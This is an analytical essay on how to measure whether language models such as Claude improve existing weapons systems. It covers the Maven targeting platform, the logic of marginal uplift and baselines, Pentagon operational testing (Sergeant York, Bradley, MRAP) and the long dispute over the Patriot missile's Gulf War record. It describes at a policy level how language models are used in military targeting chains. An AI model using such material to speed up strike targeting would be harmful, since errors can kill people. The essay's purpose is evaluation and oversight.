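# Measuring whether language models improve existing weapons systems

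## What would it mean for a language model to improve an existing weapons system?

A weapons system includes the missile or shell, the sensors that find a target, the software that carries and sorts their data, the crew, and the procedures that determine who may approve an attack. Armed forces are now adding language models (general-purpose AI trained mainly on text, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini) to systems that already worked without them. Results may well improve afterwards, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the language model, because new sensors, other software and better-practised crews often arrive at about the same time.

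The targeting chain runs from finding a possible target, through checking, approval and engagement, to assessing the result. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps rehearses it. Soldiers look for potential targets, identify and locate them, filter them down to the lawful and valid ones, rank those, assign them to firing units and fire. Analysts then examine the damage. Most of this work is handling information, and language models have so far been used mostly for that part of the chain.

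Early military uses of language models were close to office work. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024) found American units using them to summarise policy manuals, draft flight-test documents, maintain software and run wargames. The Marine Corps used a model called Hermes to help planners refine courses of action, which are proposed plans for matching forces and weapons to a military task. At an Air Force hackathon, a team used a model to summarise incoming mission reports, which takes several people weeks by hand. None of these uses involved guiding a munition. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) also concluded that language models were best suited to summarising and drafting, but it used GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed.

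### The Maven Smart System, with and without a language model

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, or Maven, the US military's main AI-supported targeting and command software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to use AI to review drone footage that tired analysts were missing. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employee protests. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over as the main industrial partner and built the current platform.

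The first attempt disappointed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a Palantir conference that the image-recognition models could detect cars and people perfectly well. According to Pirate Wires, an online publication that reported the talk, the problem was the procedures around them, which ran on whiteboards, PowerPoint, paper, chat and email and could not use the models' output. This matters for measurement because the models did their own job but added little to the system.

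Before Claude was added, Maven combined three things. Image recognition marked possible targets in satellite and drone pictures for an analyst to confirm or reject. Data fusion put reports from many kinds of sensors on a single map; the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Workflow software passed each target from the analyst to the person who approves strikes, then to the firing unit, and then back to analysts for damage assessment. Recent American operations also drew on decades of trial and error in gathering intelligence, analysing targets and coordinating forces, according to an essay published by Georgia Tech (2026).

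Maven later gained access to language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. In November 2024 Palantir announced with Anthropic and Amazon that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was available on that platform to American intelligence and defence agencies. The announcement listed its intended uses as processing large amounts of complex data, finding patterns, and reviewing and preparing documents. CSIS, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, describes a tool for working with files that a user uploads, a set of interactive assistants, a way to build new functions without writing code, and a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models could also help analysts interpret an enemy's intent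 and develop courses of action.

In one of Palantir's demonstrations, which NDTV relayed from Wired, radar or satellite imagery reveals unusual enemy activity and the system alerts an analyst, who only then puts questions to the chatbot. The table shows this division of labour between the chatbot and the rest of the system along the whole targeting chain, as far as CSIS and Probasco describe it.

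| Step | Other software and people | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Image recognition marks objects in pictures and video | Looks for patterns across thousands of detections |
| Checking | Analysts confirm or reject the marks, using one map | Answers questions and summarises documents |
| Planning and approval | An algorithm ranks available forces by time, distance and fuel; commanders decide | Drafts courses of action |
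| Engagement | Firing units carry out the order | No role described |
| Assessing the result | Analysts study sensor feeds and record damage | General question-and-document tools only |

Events in 2026 showed that Maven doesn't depend on any one language model. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the limits that Anthropic placed on military use of Claude. In March a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that the Marines would use Maven without Claude (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). By September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was telling reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

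Maven and the language model it uses are not completely separate. ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, citing Reuters, reported that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Such a workflow can keep running after an operator switches the chatbot off. Anyone comparing Maven with and without a language model has to decide whether to count these workflows as part of the model or the platform, and should state that choice.

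### Marginal uplift depends on the baseline

Marginal uplift is the change in a system's results that adding the language model causes, with everything else held the same. The baseline is the system, crew and procedures as they perform without it. So, for any result one cares to measure:

marginal uplift = result with the language model − result at the baseline

The difficulty in calculating a language model's contribution is choosing the right baseline to subtract, as an example with invented figures shows. An old process handles 20 cases an hour. A new platform with better data links and image recognition handles 60, and the same platform with a language model handles 66. The whole package has added 46 cases an hour, and its maker can truthfully advertise that output has more than tripled. The language model has added 6 cases an hour, which is a 10% increase over the platform without it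 and about 13% of the total gain.

Both comparisons are legitimate, but they inform different decisions. A legislature deciding whether the whole modernisation was worth its price needs the 46. A commander deciding whether to switch on the language model, or keep paying for it, needs the 6, because the platform will be there either way. Presenting the 46 as evidence about the commander's decision causes confusion.

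*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Comparing today's Maven with those older systems would measure the combined effect of consolidation, image recognition and the language model. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok inside Maven would compare the models only with each other, so it would show no difference if both were useless.

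The order in which the pieces are added also affects the answer. In the invented example, someone could have added the language model to the old process first, while most reports were still on paper and the model could not read them.

| Cases an hour (invented) | Without language model | With language model | Marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old process | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| New platform | 60 | 66 | 6 |

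Neither 0 nor 6 is the model's true worth. The platform makes the model useful, so part of the gain comes from the two together, and subtraction can't divide that part fairly between them. This problem could easily arise in practice. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) studied how AI decision-support software might help plan air sorties and resupply artillery. They concluded that the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. A language model would probably look like a failure if it were introduced before that problem was fixed, and might get credit for the improved access to data if it were introduced afterwards.

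### Which result should improve?

So far the example has used cases an hour, which is a measure of throughput, the number of decisions or targets processed per unit of time. Throughput and the number of seconds taken to draft a plan are measures of performance, which record how well a component does its own task. A language model can improve these without improving measures of effectiveness, such as the share of valid targets that a unit correctly engaged, which record how far the mission achieved its purpose.

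Public statements about Maven mostly concern throughput. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran. That figure does not show how many of the targets were valid, what the strikes achieved, or how many targets the same forces would have struck with the language model switched off. GZERO Media (2026) relays Manson's report that the system went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once language models were added. This allows a before-and-after comparison, but only of the number of targets processed.

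General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps, judged progress more by what Probasco calls mission achievement than by software milestones. She describes mission achievement as "the efficiency of targeting", which is narrower than whether a mission achieved its purpose. Army leaders later set a goal of a thousand high-quality decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. The hourly rate is easy to measure, but judging whether the decisions were high-quality requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what was actually there and what happened.

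Speed, accuracy, cost and harm avoided can each move separately. In Probasco's account the 18th Airborne's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than two thousand. Taken at face value, that is a vast saving in staff and no gain at all in the cell's results. (It also predates Claude's arrival, so Claude cannot have caused it.)

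A language model can make a weapons system faster but less accurate. Suppose the invented platform from earlier gets 57 of its 60 cases right, and with the language model it handles 66 and gets 60 right. Throughput has risen by 6 and correct answers by 3, but wrong answers have doubled from 3 to 6. If a wrong answer means a truck sent to the wrong depot, the crew has probably gained, but if it means a strike on the wrong building, most people would call the change a loss. Judging whether the system has improved therefore requires someone to decide how much a mistake weighs against a correct result.

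Harm avoided is the hardest of these to count because it consists of events that did not happen, but it could be where a language model helps most. Mistakes already happen without one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, and observe that errors persist despite large staffs and rigorous processes. A model that caught one such error a year might not increase the number of cases handled per hour, so measuring only that number would miss the benefit.

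### Zero, negative and local

Uplift can be zero because something else already does the job. Armed forces have long used AI to manage inventories, for instance, and Johansson and Riihonen thought it unclear whether language models offered any substantial benefit over those tools. Uplift can also be zero when the language model speeds up a step that was not delaying the others.

Ordinary errors can be enough to cause negative uplift. Suppose the crew on the invented platform handles 60 cases an hour, one at a time. The language model saves 10 seconds of reading per case, but its summaries are wrong often enough that a careful operator spends 15 seconds checking each one against the original. Every case now takes 65 seconds, and output falls to about 55 an hour. The crew could regain its speed by skipping the checks, but that would let the errors through. Caballero and Jenkins warned that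 in armed conflict even a tool that only writes summaries could have catastrophic effects if senior commanders rely on a summary containing something the model made up. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the policy research institute IAPS, adds corrupt and outdated data to the faults that can spread through such software into use.

Any measurement of uplift is also specific to a crew, a task and a baseline, and it can go out of date as crews learn and their software changes. The 18th Airborne's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting. A measurement of Maven's value in 2020 would have been a poor guide to its value in 2022. The gain from a language model inside Maven probably also varies by model and task. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok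 much faster than either, with the choice depending on the mission. These are impressions, and nobody has published measurements to support them.

The computer systems on which people use a language model may matter as much as the model. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect the military's chatbot service to an inbox. This is one person's guess about office work, but if it is roughly right, trials on the official's home and work computers would find very different uplift from language models of similar ability.

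## How does independent operational testing judge a weapon?

In 1983 Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to find out whether military equipment works for the people who will fight with it. It did so after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed embarrassingly in tests, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a watchdog group that campaigns for stronger testing. Some critics also thought the Army was too close to its suppliers. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984) complained that a former executive of the Sergeant York's manufacturer had sat on the board that authorised its production.

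### What the law requires

The U.S. Code defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The definition covers key components as well as whole weapons, so testers could in principle apply it to a language model inside a targeting system.

Section 139 of title 10, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, gives the director's office its independence. The President appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent. The President can dismiss the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director does not answer to the officials who buy weapons and can go straight to the Secretary of Defense. The director can also see any record and send observers to any operational test.

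Section 4171 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code adds rules for testing major weapons programmes. The director must approve the test plan and its funding in writing before testing starts. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in jobs they would also do in combat, and a contractor that helped develop the system may not help decide how testers collect data or judge performance. A study that relies only on computer models or simulation does not count as operational testing. After testing, the director reports on whether it was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon can't make a final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production (small early batches) until Congress has received the report in the same form as the Secretary did.

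Under Section 4171, the Pentagon can't put a weapon into full production until Congress has the report, but it can go ahead even if the report is unfavourable.

In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered the office's staff cut by more than half. That December, Congress exempted new software programmes from the initial operational test, according to PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*.

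### Developmental and operational tests

A developmental test checks whether a system meets its technical specification, usually with the developer's help and while engineers can still change the design. An operational test checks whether ordinary military users can accomplish a mission with it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) says the Air Force has traditionally run the two in sequence. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that passes but then fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

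Passing a developmental test doesn't always show that a weapon can do its job. DOT&E's *FY 2016 Annual Report* (2016) gives the example of the P-8A Poseidon, an aircraft that the Navy bought largely to hunt submarines. Its key requirements were that it be reliable, have radios and self-protection features, and carry enough torpedoes and sonobuoys (floating sensors that listen for submarines). An aircraft could have met all of these requirements without ever finding a submarine, so the testers worked with the Navy to add measures of how well crews hunted them.

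The Army made a similar mistake with a set of battlefield sensors for infantry. Some only had to produce images in which a human face was recognisable at a given distance. In a realistic trial, soldiers playing the enemy easily spotted the large antennas that sent the images back. Many of the sensors met the requirement but were of no use to the troops, and the Army cancelled those parts of the programme.

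### How an operational test works

Each service's operational test agency runs the trials and reports to the head of the service. DOT&E approves the plans for the programmes it oversees, watches the trials and analyses the data separately. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out the procedure.

Planners begin with missions, drawing scenarios from how the service intends to fight and from its lists of essential tasks. For a patrol aircraft, for example, they plan tests of whether a crew can find and attack a submarine.

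They then choose measures that let them answer the question with an affordable number of trials. Suppose a missile must hit at least 90% of the time. To show this with 95% confidence from hits and misses alone, testers would need 29 hits in a row, because a missile that hits exactly 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing that (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). If one shot missed, they would have to fire many more. Recording how far each shot lands from its target gives more information per shot. DOT&E applied the same reasoning to a Navy air-defence radar. Verifying one of the radar's requirements would have taken hundreds of mock missiles, so the Navy switched to measures such as time and range.

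The test plan records the purpose, the schedule, the data the testers need and the known limitations. It also sets the number of trials, which is often disputed. The Navy once asked to cut the test of a long-range anti-ship missile from 12 shots to 6 to save money. The director refused because the smaller test would have left out some target ranges and angles of approach, and because 12 shots were barely enough to check the simulation that the rest of the evaluation depended on.

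Nobody can test a weapon in every condition it might be used in, so planners choose a sample. They list the factors likely to change the result, such as the type of enemy air defence, and vary them deliberately so that a limited number of trials covers the range. This method, which statisticians call design of experiments, can also expose gaps in evidence that looks plentiful. The Navy argued that a missile kit for its KC-130J tanker aircraft needed only limited testing because the kit had already proved itself in combat. DOT&E examined the combat records and found that they mostly covered daytime attacks on stationary targets from one altitude, with very little on night attacks or moving targets.

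Trained military operators carry out the missions with equipment that matches what the service will field, against a realistic enemy and with the supporting systems they would have in war. For programmes that DOT&E oversees, testers need its agreement to change the test plan, including to drop a difficult part. If required data are missing, the test is incomplete unless the director waives the requirement.

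Scoring a test involves judgement, because someone has to decide which breakdowns count as failures and which data are valid. For example, the Navy's unmanned minehunting vehicle had to run for an average of 75 hours between failures serious enough to affect the mission. Pentagon acquisition officials cited an estimate of 75.3 hours, while DOT&E's estimate, based on tests from 2013, was 31.3 hours. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of getting through t hours without one is e^(−t/T), where T is the average time between them. For a 24-hour mission, that chance is 73% using the officials' figure and 46% using DOT&E's. This account of the dispute comes from DOT&E, which was a party to it, but the Navy did cancel the minehunting programme in 2016 after an independent review.

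Testers judge a weapon's effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Effectiveness is how well a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions, so it depends on both the troops and the machine. Suitability is whether the unit can keep the system working in the field, and includes reliability, maintenance, training and ease of use. Survivability is whether the system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission.

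Soldiers found one Army communications network hard to operate even when its hardware and software worked properly, and restarting it after a failure could take 40 minutes to an hour. Poor suitability can also make a weapon ineffective. DOT&E calculated that the gear that stops landing aircraft on the carrier *Gerald R. Ford* had less than a 0.2% chance of lasting one day of sustained operations without a serious failure.

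The testers' verdict applies only to the version they tested. When the Pentagon modifies a system already in service, such as by adding a language model, the 2024 procedure provides for a follow-on test to see whether performance has changed.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York, also called DIVAD (for divisional air defence), was meant to protect tanks and other front-line forces from aircraft. Washington Monthly put its price at $6.8 million to $8 million, four times that of the tanks it would defend.

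The gun's 1984 tests damaged the Army's reputation. According to Defense Media Network, some of the target drones carried radar reflectors, and Representative Dennis Smith accused the Army of faking results. Reflectors can be legitimate, because a small drone returns a weaker radar echo than a real aircraft, but they also make a target easier to find. Congress then allowed the programme to continue only if the Pentagon certified that the gun met the performance specifications in its contract. That is a developmental standard, and a gun could meet it yet fail to protect the tanks around it.

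The final trials, in May 1985, tested the gun in simulated battles. The Army and senior Pentagon officials disagreed about how far away the enemy helicopters should be. The Army thought an attack from six kilometres was largely theoretical, since Soviet pilots could not hit targets from that far away in a real battle, especially over Europe's hills and under its frequent cloud. Stars and Stripes (1985) reported that Pentagon officials overruled the Army. The pilots playing the Soviet side hovered up to six kilometres away and demolished the forces the gun was meant to protect.

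Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the DIVAD gun programme on 27 August 1985, when the Army had received 64 of a planned 614 guns. The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985) quotes him as saying that the tests showed only "marginal improvements" over current air-defence weapons, and that the gun was "not worth the additional cost". He also gave its failure to hit distant helicopters as a major reason. The director of the test office, Jack Krings, told Time that the gun "was not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces during simulated combat".

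Weinberger was applying the logic of marginal uplift to a whole weapon.

The Army's complaint about the six kilometres was serious, because a test at shorter range would probably have made the gun look better, though perhaps not good enough. According to Stars and Stripes' *Problems with antiaircraft gun reported* (1985), senior officials told Weinberger days before the cancellation that the gun was still having trouble tracking and destroying targets, although an Army testing official still considered it workable.

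### The Bradley and live-fire tests

The Bradley is an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) describes the Army's early tests of its ability to survive a hit as unrealistic. Critics, the best known of them Air Force colonel James Burton, disputed what the Army fired at the vehicle and what it put inside. A Bradley goes into combat full of fuel and ammunition, and the critics said that shooting at vehicles without these would miss the fires and explosions that kill crews.

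Congress responded in 1986 by passing what is now section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. It requires testers to load a vehicle with all the flammable and explosive material it normally carries, then fire at it with weapons the enemy is likely to use. They must focus mainly on casualties among the people inside, and must test early enough for designers to fix any problems found. The Secretary of Defense can waive full testing by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and explaining how the Pentagon will evaluate the vehicle instead. The law also covers upgrades likely to change a vehicle's survivability significantly.

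During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, a similar argument came up over heavily armoured trucks called MRAPs. The programme office planned to test them only against the explosive charges in their specification, which were smaller than bombs already known to be in use in those countries. DOT&E insisted on larger charges. The tests revealed serious weaknesses and large differences between truck models, and the military modified trucks already in service. DOT&E says this probably saved lives, which seems plausible to me, though nobody can count how many.

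### Comparison tests

Most of these tests measure a system against its requirements, but a comparison test measures it against whatever it will replace. DOT&E's *Baseline Evaluation Guidance* describes having one unit attempt a mission with the new system and another attempt it with the old one, then comparing how well each did. To make the comparison fair, testers try to keep the mission, the terrain, the time available, and the size and skill of both the friendly and enemy forces the same.

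The guidance and the 2016 annual report describe several examples.

| New system | Compared with | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Block III helicopter | Apache Block II | The older helicopters could not complete a mission in high, hot, windy conditions; the new ones did so with power to spare |
| M2A3 Bradley | M2A1 Bradley | A unit with one version fought a unit with the other |
| Virginia-class submarine | Los Angeles class | The new submarine did as well or better in every mission area |
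| Torpedo with a new guidance section | Same torpedo with the old section | Both versions ran through identical simulated scenarios |

The Virginia submarine is the clearest example of how comparing a weapon with its predecessor can change the verdict. It missed two of its key performance thresholds and might have failed if judged against its requirements alone. DOT&E judged it effective and suitable because it was at least as good as the submarine it was replacing. The guidance calls the Apache result decisive but gives no scores for it.

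The torpedo test is the closest to the test a language model would need, because only one component changed. The simulation used real torpedo hardware and allowed many well-controlled runs, and a few trials in the water checked that it was accurate. A language model is harder to test this way because its effect depends on the people using it, and a crew that has seen a scenario once will remember it.

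Programmes have several reasons to skip comparison tests, which are optional. Under a 2017 law, the services "may" send Congress a report comparing a new system with the old one, and only where the data already exist without extra testing. A programme also pays for its own operational tests, so adding a second unit with the old equipment would mean paying for a result that could embarrass it. Sometimes there is no comparable older system.

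Chance can also make one system look better than the other. In an invented example, a unit with the old system succeeds in 6 missions out of 10 and a unit with the new one succeeds in 8. Even if both units had a 70% chance of success on every mission, a gap of two or more successes would appear nearly half the time. Planners can reduce the effect of chance by matching trials in pairs, as they intended to do when comparing the F-35A with the older A-10 in attacks supporting ground troops, but they still need enough pairs.

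### Is it worth the time and money?

The main objection to operational testing is that it is slow and expensive and keeps troops waiting for useful equipment. Smith complained about the cost of both the Sergeant York gun and its tests. The Navy cited tight budgets and combat experience when it asked to shorten its missile tests, and Congress justified the 2025 exemption partly as a way to deliver equipment faster.

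Testers reply that finding a fault late costs far more. DOT&E's 2016 report cites a Pentagon estimate that the department had spent $58 billion over two decades on programmes it later cancelled. We can't tell from that figure how much testing would have saved, since the Pentagon also cancels programmes for reasons that no test would reveal. The Sergeant York is a better example. The Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Down a Loser* put spending on it so far at $1.8 billion and the saving from cancellation at $3 billion. The tests helped to save that $3 billion, and realistic tests earlier in the programme might have saved some of the $1.8 billion.

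Testers also dispute that they always delay programs. DOT&E published more than 20 early reports on urgently needed equipment between 2009 and 2016. It sometimes recommended cancelling tests, including a 2015 evaluation of an early version of the F-35, on the grounds that everyone already knew the aircraft was not ready. Statistical planning can also show when another trial would add too little information to justify its cost. These accounts come from the testers themselves, but the individual cases are specific enough to be persuasive.

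The office now puts more weight on speed. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), its acting head, Carroll Quade, called for greatly reducing or even eliminating the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Sharing data across all three should find problems sooner and avoid repeating trials. It would also make the final verdict depend more on contractors' data, so someone independent would need to check how the contractors collected it.

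## Why have some weapons' success rates been disputed for years?

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and people can dispute both numbers. They can disagree about what counts as a success, whether anybody could see what happened, and which attempts to include. Operational testers try to settle these questions before a trial starts, but nobody settles them before combat. The people with the best access to combat records are often those who built or bought the weapon.

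After the 1991 Gulf War, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked manufacturers' and the Pentagon's claims about stealth aircraft, Tomahawk cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found many of the claims overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify. The most heated dispute over a weapon's performance in that war was about the Patriot missile.

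### The Patriot's record in the Gulf War

The Army developed Patriot to shoot down aircraft and later modified it to stop short-range ballistic missiles. In 1991 it became the first ballistic missile defence used in combat. Its targets were Scuds, Soviet-designed missiles that Iraq had lengthened to reach Israel and much of Saudi Arabia. The longer Scuds tended to break up on the way down, so the warhead fell with a stream of debris behind it. Iraq launched 81 of them. Patriot should have been able to engage about 44, 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999). An engagement here means all the Patriots fired at one Scud.

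Viewers around the world watched the explosions live on television and assumed they were hits. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, once put the record at 33 out of 33, and President George H. W. Bush put it at 41 out of 42. The official figure then fell in stages.

| Date | Figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| During the war | 33 of 33; 41 of 42 | Scuds intercepted |
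| March 1991 | 45 of 47 (96%) | Scuds intercepted, out of those that crews fired at |
| May 1991 | 69% | Warheads destroyed, disabled or diverted, out of those that Patriot should have been able to engage |
| April 1992 | 59% | The same, after the Army rechecked its evidence |
| April 1992 | 25% | Warheads that the Army had high confidence Patriot had destroyed or disabled |
| September 1992 | 9% | Engagements in which GAO found strong evidence of this |

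The 69% and 59% are averages across Saudi Arabia and Israel. In April 1992, for example, the Army claimed success against 70% of the Scuds over Saudi Arabia (about 20 of 28) and 40% of those over Israel (about 6 of 16). Together, that is about 26 of 44, or 59%.

The Army had little hard evidence for any of these figures. Patriot units did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because the Army feared they could make the system malfunction. Operators could print some radar data by pressing a button, but few did so under attack. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a review for Congress, found such printouts for only about a fifth of the warhead kills the Army claimed.

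The Patriot's own "probable kill" signal was also weak evidence of a kill, because it showed only that the missile had exploded near the point where the computer had calculated a target would be. The Patriot programme's chief engineer told GAO that the system could record a probable kill even when the missile exploded at up to six times the distance needed for a kill.

The Army therefore relied on two documents, one of which was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled from telephone calls. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony to Congress on GAO's behalf, reports that Patriot operators sometimes claimed to have destroyed more warheads than there were missiles launched. The officer responsible for the spreadsheet said he had made it to keep up with events and never meant anyone to use it to analyse performance.

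The other document was a draft report on ground damage, based largely on the work of one engineer who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia. He reached each site days or weeks after the impact, by which time people had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. His report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements and counted a warhead as destroyed unless somebody had found damage. That assumption is sensible in a city, where people would notice a large explosion, but not in the desert. Hildreth found that in about a fifth of the claimed kills, the warhead could have come down in open or thinly populated country.

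The Army dropped the spreadsheet and lowered its claims under questioning from Congress. Major General Jay Garner still told the hearing that Patriot had delivered "a miracle performance" and that the Army had collected data as well as it could in a war.

### Why 9% was not the success rate

GAO then examined the engagements in which the Army had the most confidence, about 11 of the 44. It found strong evidence that Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead in about 4 of them. Examples in GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) include a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, and radar data that showed a Scud slowing dramatically amid debris. The evidence for the other 7 was weaker, because a Patriot coming close to a Scud, or a lack of reported damage on the ground, doesn't prove a kill.

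The 9% figure is the share of engagements with strong proof of success, 4 out of 44. Patriot did not necessarily fail in the other 40. The Army counted 22 of them as successes, but the evidence was weaker for 7, and the Army had less confidence in the other 15, which GAO did not examine closely. The Army did not count the remaining 18 as successes. If any of the 22 unproven successes were real, the true rate was higher than 9%.

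Some readers still treated 9% as the success rate. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* said that "a strong case can be made" that Patriots hit only 9% of the warheads. The committee acknowledged that the true number could be higher, but it also had doubts about the few best-supported hits. Raytheon, which made the Patriot, later protested that GAO had never set a success rate of its own. That is correct, but it doesn't support the Army's 59% either, since GAO's report was subtitled *Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*.

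### Measuring misses from television footage

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and former Pentagon weapons consultant, thought television footage was better evidence. Crews had filmed many of the engagements, often from hotel roofs. He and his MIT colleague George Lewis collected the tapes, unedited where possible, and used them to measure how far the Patriots had missed.

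A news camera takes 30 pictures a second, and a Scud at typical interception height falls at about 2 kilometres a second, so it moves roughly 67 metres between pictures. Postol and Lewis used this distance to estimate how far from a Scud's warhead a Patriot exploded. They found the first picture in which the explosion appeared, then measured how many of these 67-metre lengths separated it from the warhead.

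The Scud might have moved by up to one jump between the explosion and the picture, so they had to allow for that. If J is the length of a jump as it appears on the screen and N is the number of jumps in the gap, then:

true miss distance ≥ J × (N − 1)

Filming from an angle can make a distance look shorter than it was but never longer, so this gives a minimum distance. Postol and Lewis called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap was at least three jumps. With a 67-metre jump, that puts the Patriot at least 134 metres from the warhead. A Patriot had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres of a warhead to have a good chance of destroying it.

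They applied this method to as many as 32 attempts against 17 Scuds and found 24 clear misses. In the other 8, the glare of the explosion covered the warhead, so they couldn't measure the distance and looked at what happened next. Postol (1992) described one such case to Congress, in which the warhead came out of the glare still moving forward and exploded on the ground about 11 seconds later. He thought the Patriot had probably homed in on a piece of the Scud's fuel tank.

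Postol and Lewis eventually scored 29 engagements, after adding 12 Scuds with less complete footage. They counted 28 failures and no destroyed warheads, and couldn't settle the remaining case.

### The critics' replies

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist then at CSIS, told Congress that the cameras would make hits look like misses. If a Patriot exploded just in front of a Scud, as it should, the Scud would have moved past the explosion by the time the camera took its next picture. This is true, but subtracting the distance the Scud travels between pictures corrects for it. Zimmerman also tried to measure distances in the video by assuming that the explosion was about 9 metres wide. He withdrew that analysis in 1993, after accepting that the explosions looked far larger than that on video.

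Official bodies sided with critics of the video analysis but measured little themselves. The Army's White Sands test range concluded that the tapes held no useful information about Patriot's performance, but it had worked almost entirely from edited news broadcasts. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reported that experts in government, industry and universities considered the footage too poor to score hits and misses. GAO interviewed the experts but did no technical review of the videos.

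In 1993 the American Physical Society appointed a panel of six physicists, chaired by Jeremiah Sullivan, to look into the dispute. The panel members checked Postol and Lewis's reasoning rather than repeating their measurements. They found the method sound and most of the objections weak. For instance, some critics suspected that the bright object leading the debris was not the warhead at all. The panel replied that it typically reached the ground in about 10 seconds, as a warhead would, whereas an empty fuel tank would take 25 to 50. (One of the six still had reservations about this identification.)

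Sullivan and colleagues also showed that the two sides could not both be right. The Army's 59% success rate meant 26 successes and 18 failures. Postol and Lewis counted 28 failures on video, which is more than the Army's total even if Patriot stopped every Scud that nobody filmed. Excluding possible duplicates and the unsettled case still left 26 failures.

Stein and Kantelis, both Raytheon engineers, and Zimmerman answered the panel in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999). They argued that Postol and Lewis had set a standard for success that was almost impossible to meet, since a Scud would practically have to disintegrate in mid-air. They sorted the 29 engagements by the best reason for calling each one a failure.

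| Best reason for scoring a failure | Engagements |
|---|---|
| Extensive damage on the ground | 8 |
| Only clear misses on tape | 4 |
| A bright object left the explosion on the same course | 3 |
| A flash on the ground | 12 |
| Other | 2 |

They accepted only the 8 cases with ground damage as certain failures. They argued that a Patriot approaching at an angle could sometimes destroy a warhead and still appear to miss. They also said that in 2 of the 4 clear-miss cases, searchers had recovered Scud debris containing Patriot parts or holes from Patriot fragments. This debris is the best evidence against the video method. It would be stronger evidence if the Army had published which debris came from which Scud, because a Patriot that hit only a fuel tank would also leave holes.

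The table understates the video evidence because it lists each engagement under only one reason. Sullivan and colleagues list ten engagements in which the video showed only clear misses. Counting every engagement with either extensive ground damage or only clear misses gives 14 failures, fewer than the Army's 18. There is therefore no direct contradiction, but Patriot would have had to stop 26 of the other 30 Scuds to reach the Army's total. Whether that is believable depends mostly on the flashes.

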